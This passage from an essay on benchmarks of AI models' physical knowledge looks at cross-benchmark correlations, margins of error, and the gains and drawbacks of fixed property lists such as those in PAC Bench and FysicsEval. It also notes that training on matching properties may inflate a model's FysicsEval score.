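Some evidence on that point comes from a table by Han and colleagues, which lists several models' scores on PhysBench, QuantiPhy and FysicsEval. The correlations below exclude Claude Haiku 4.5 because the table gives it a QuantiPhy score of 22.8, which the QuantiPhy leaderboard lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.59 between PhysBench and FysicsEval's numerical predictions, 0.36 between PhysBench and QuantiPhy, and 0.05 between QuantiPhy and FysicsEval's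 predictions.

With eight models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, and they give no reason to expect a model that scores well on one physical benchmark to do well on another. This makes sense for QuantiPhy and FysicsEval, since measuring a ball's speed in a video has little in common with recalling the viscosity of oil.

### What a fixed list gains and loses

The main advantage of a fixed list is that it allows separate scores for properties that question writers would rarely think of. PAC Bench has as many pictures for stickiness as for weight. With 679 pictures, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, compared with 24 points for a property with only 17 items. The real margin for the 679 pictures is somewhat larger because they show only 116 kinds of object.

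Templates also let designers change one part of a question at a time. NewtPhys includes both technical and everyday versions of some questions, such as which object has the highest Poisson's ratio and which one "bulges out the most when you press on it". A model that can answer only the everyday version probably lacks the technical term, not the physical knowledge. Cavada and colleagues rewrote a set of questions for five levels of expertise, from a ten-year-old to a physicist, and found that most models did best with wording suited to an undergraduate.

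The drawback of a fixed list is that the question usually names the property. A PAC Bench prompt names weight, for example, so the model doesn't have to work out that weight matters, as it would have to in PACS. A robot usually has to work out which properties matter too, such as brittleness when it is about to put a vase under a stack of books.

A badly worded template also affects more items than a badly worded question. One confusing question in PACS affects about ten items, while the definition of "consumable" in PAC Bench affects every picture in that category. Designers could catch such problems by publishing the score that comes from always giving the most common label and investigating any model that scores far below it.

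Repeated formats are also easier to train for. Han and colleagues trained OmniFysics on 4.7 million generated examples built around the same 11 properties that FysicsEval covers. It has only about three billion parameters, but it scored 94.7% on FysicsEval's multiple-choice questions, ahead of GPT-5. On PhysBench, which other researchers designed, it scored 47.2%, well below GPT-5's 64.4%. Some of its lead on FysicsEval may therefore come from training on the same properties.

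Finally, a fixed list can't show which properties its designers forgot. PACS has questions about absorbency, decomposition and the pitch of a sound because individual writers thought of them, but none of the five lists includes these properties. If designers left some items unrestricted, as with quotas, they could consider adding any property that came up repeatedly in those items to the next version of the list.
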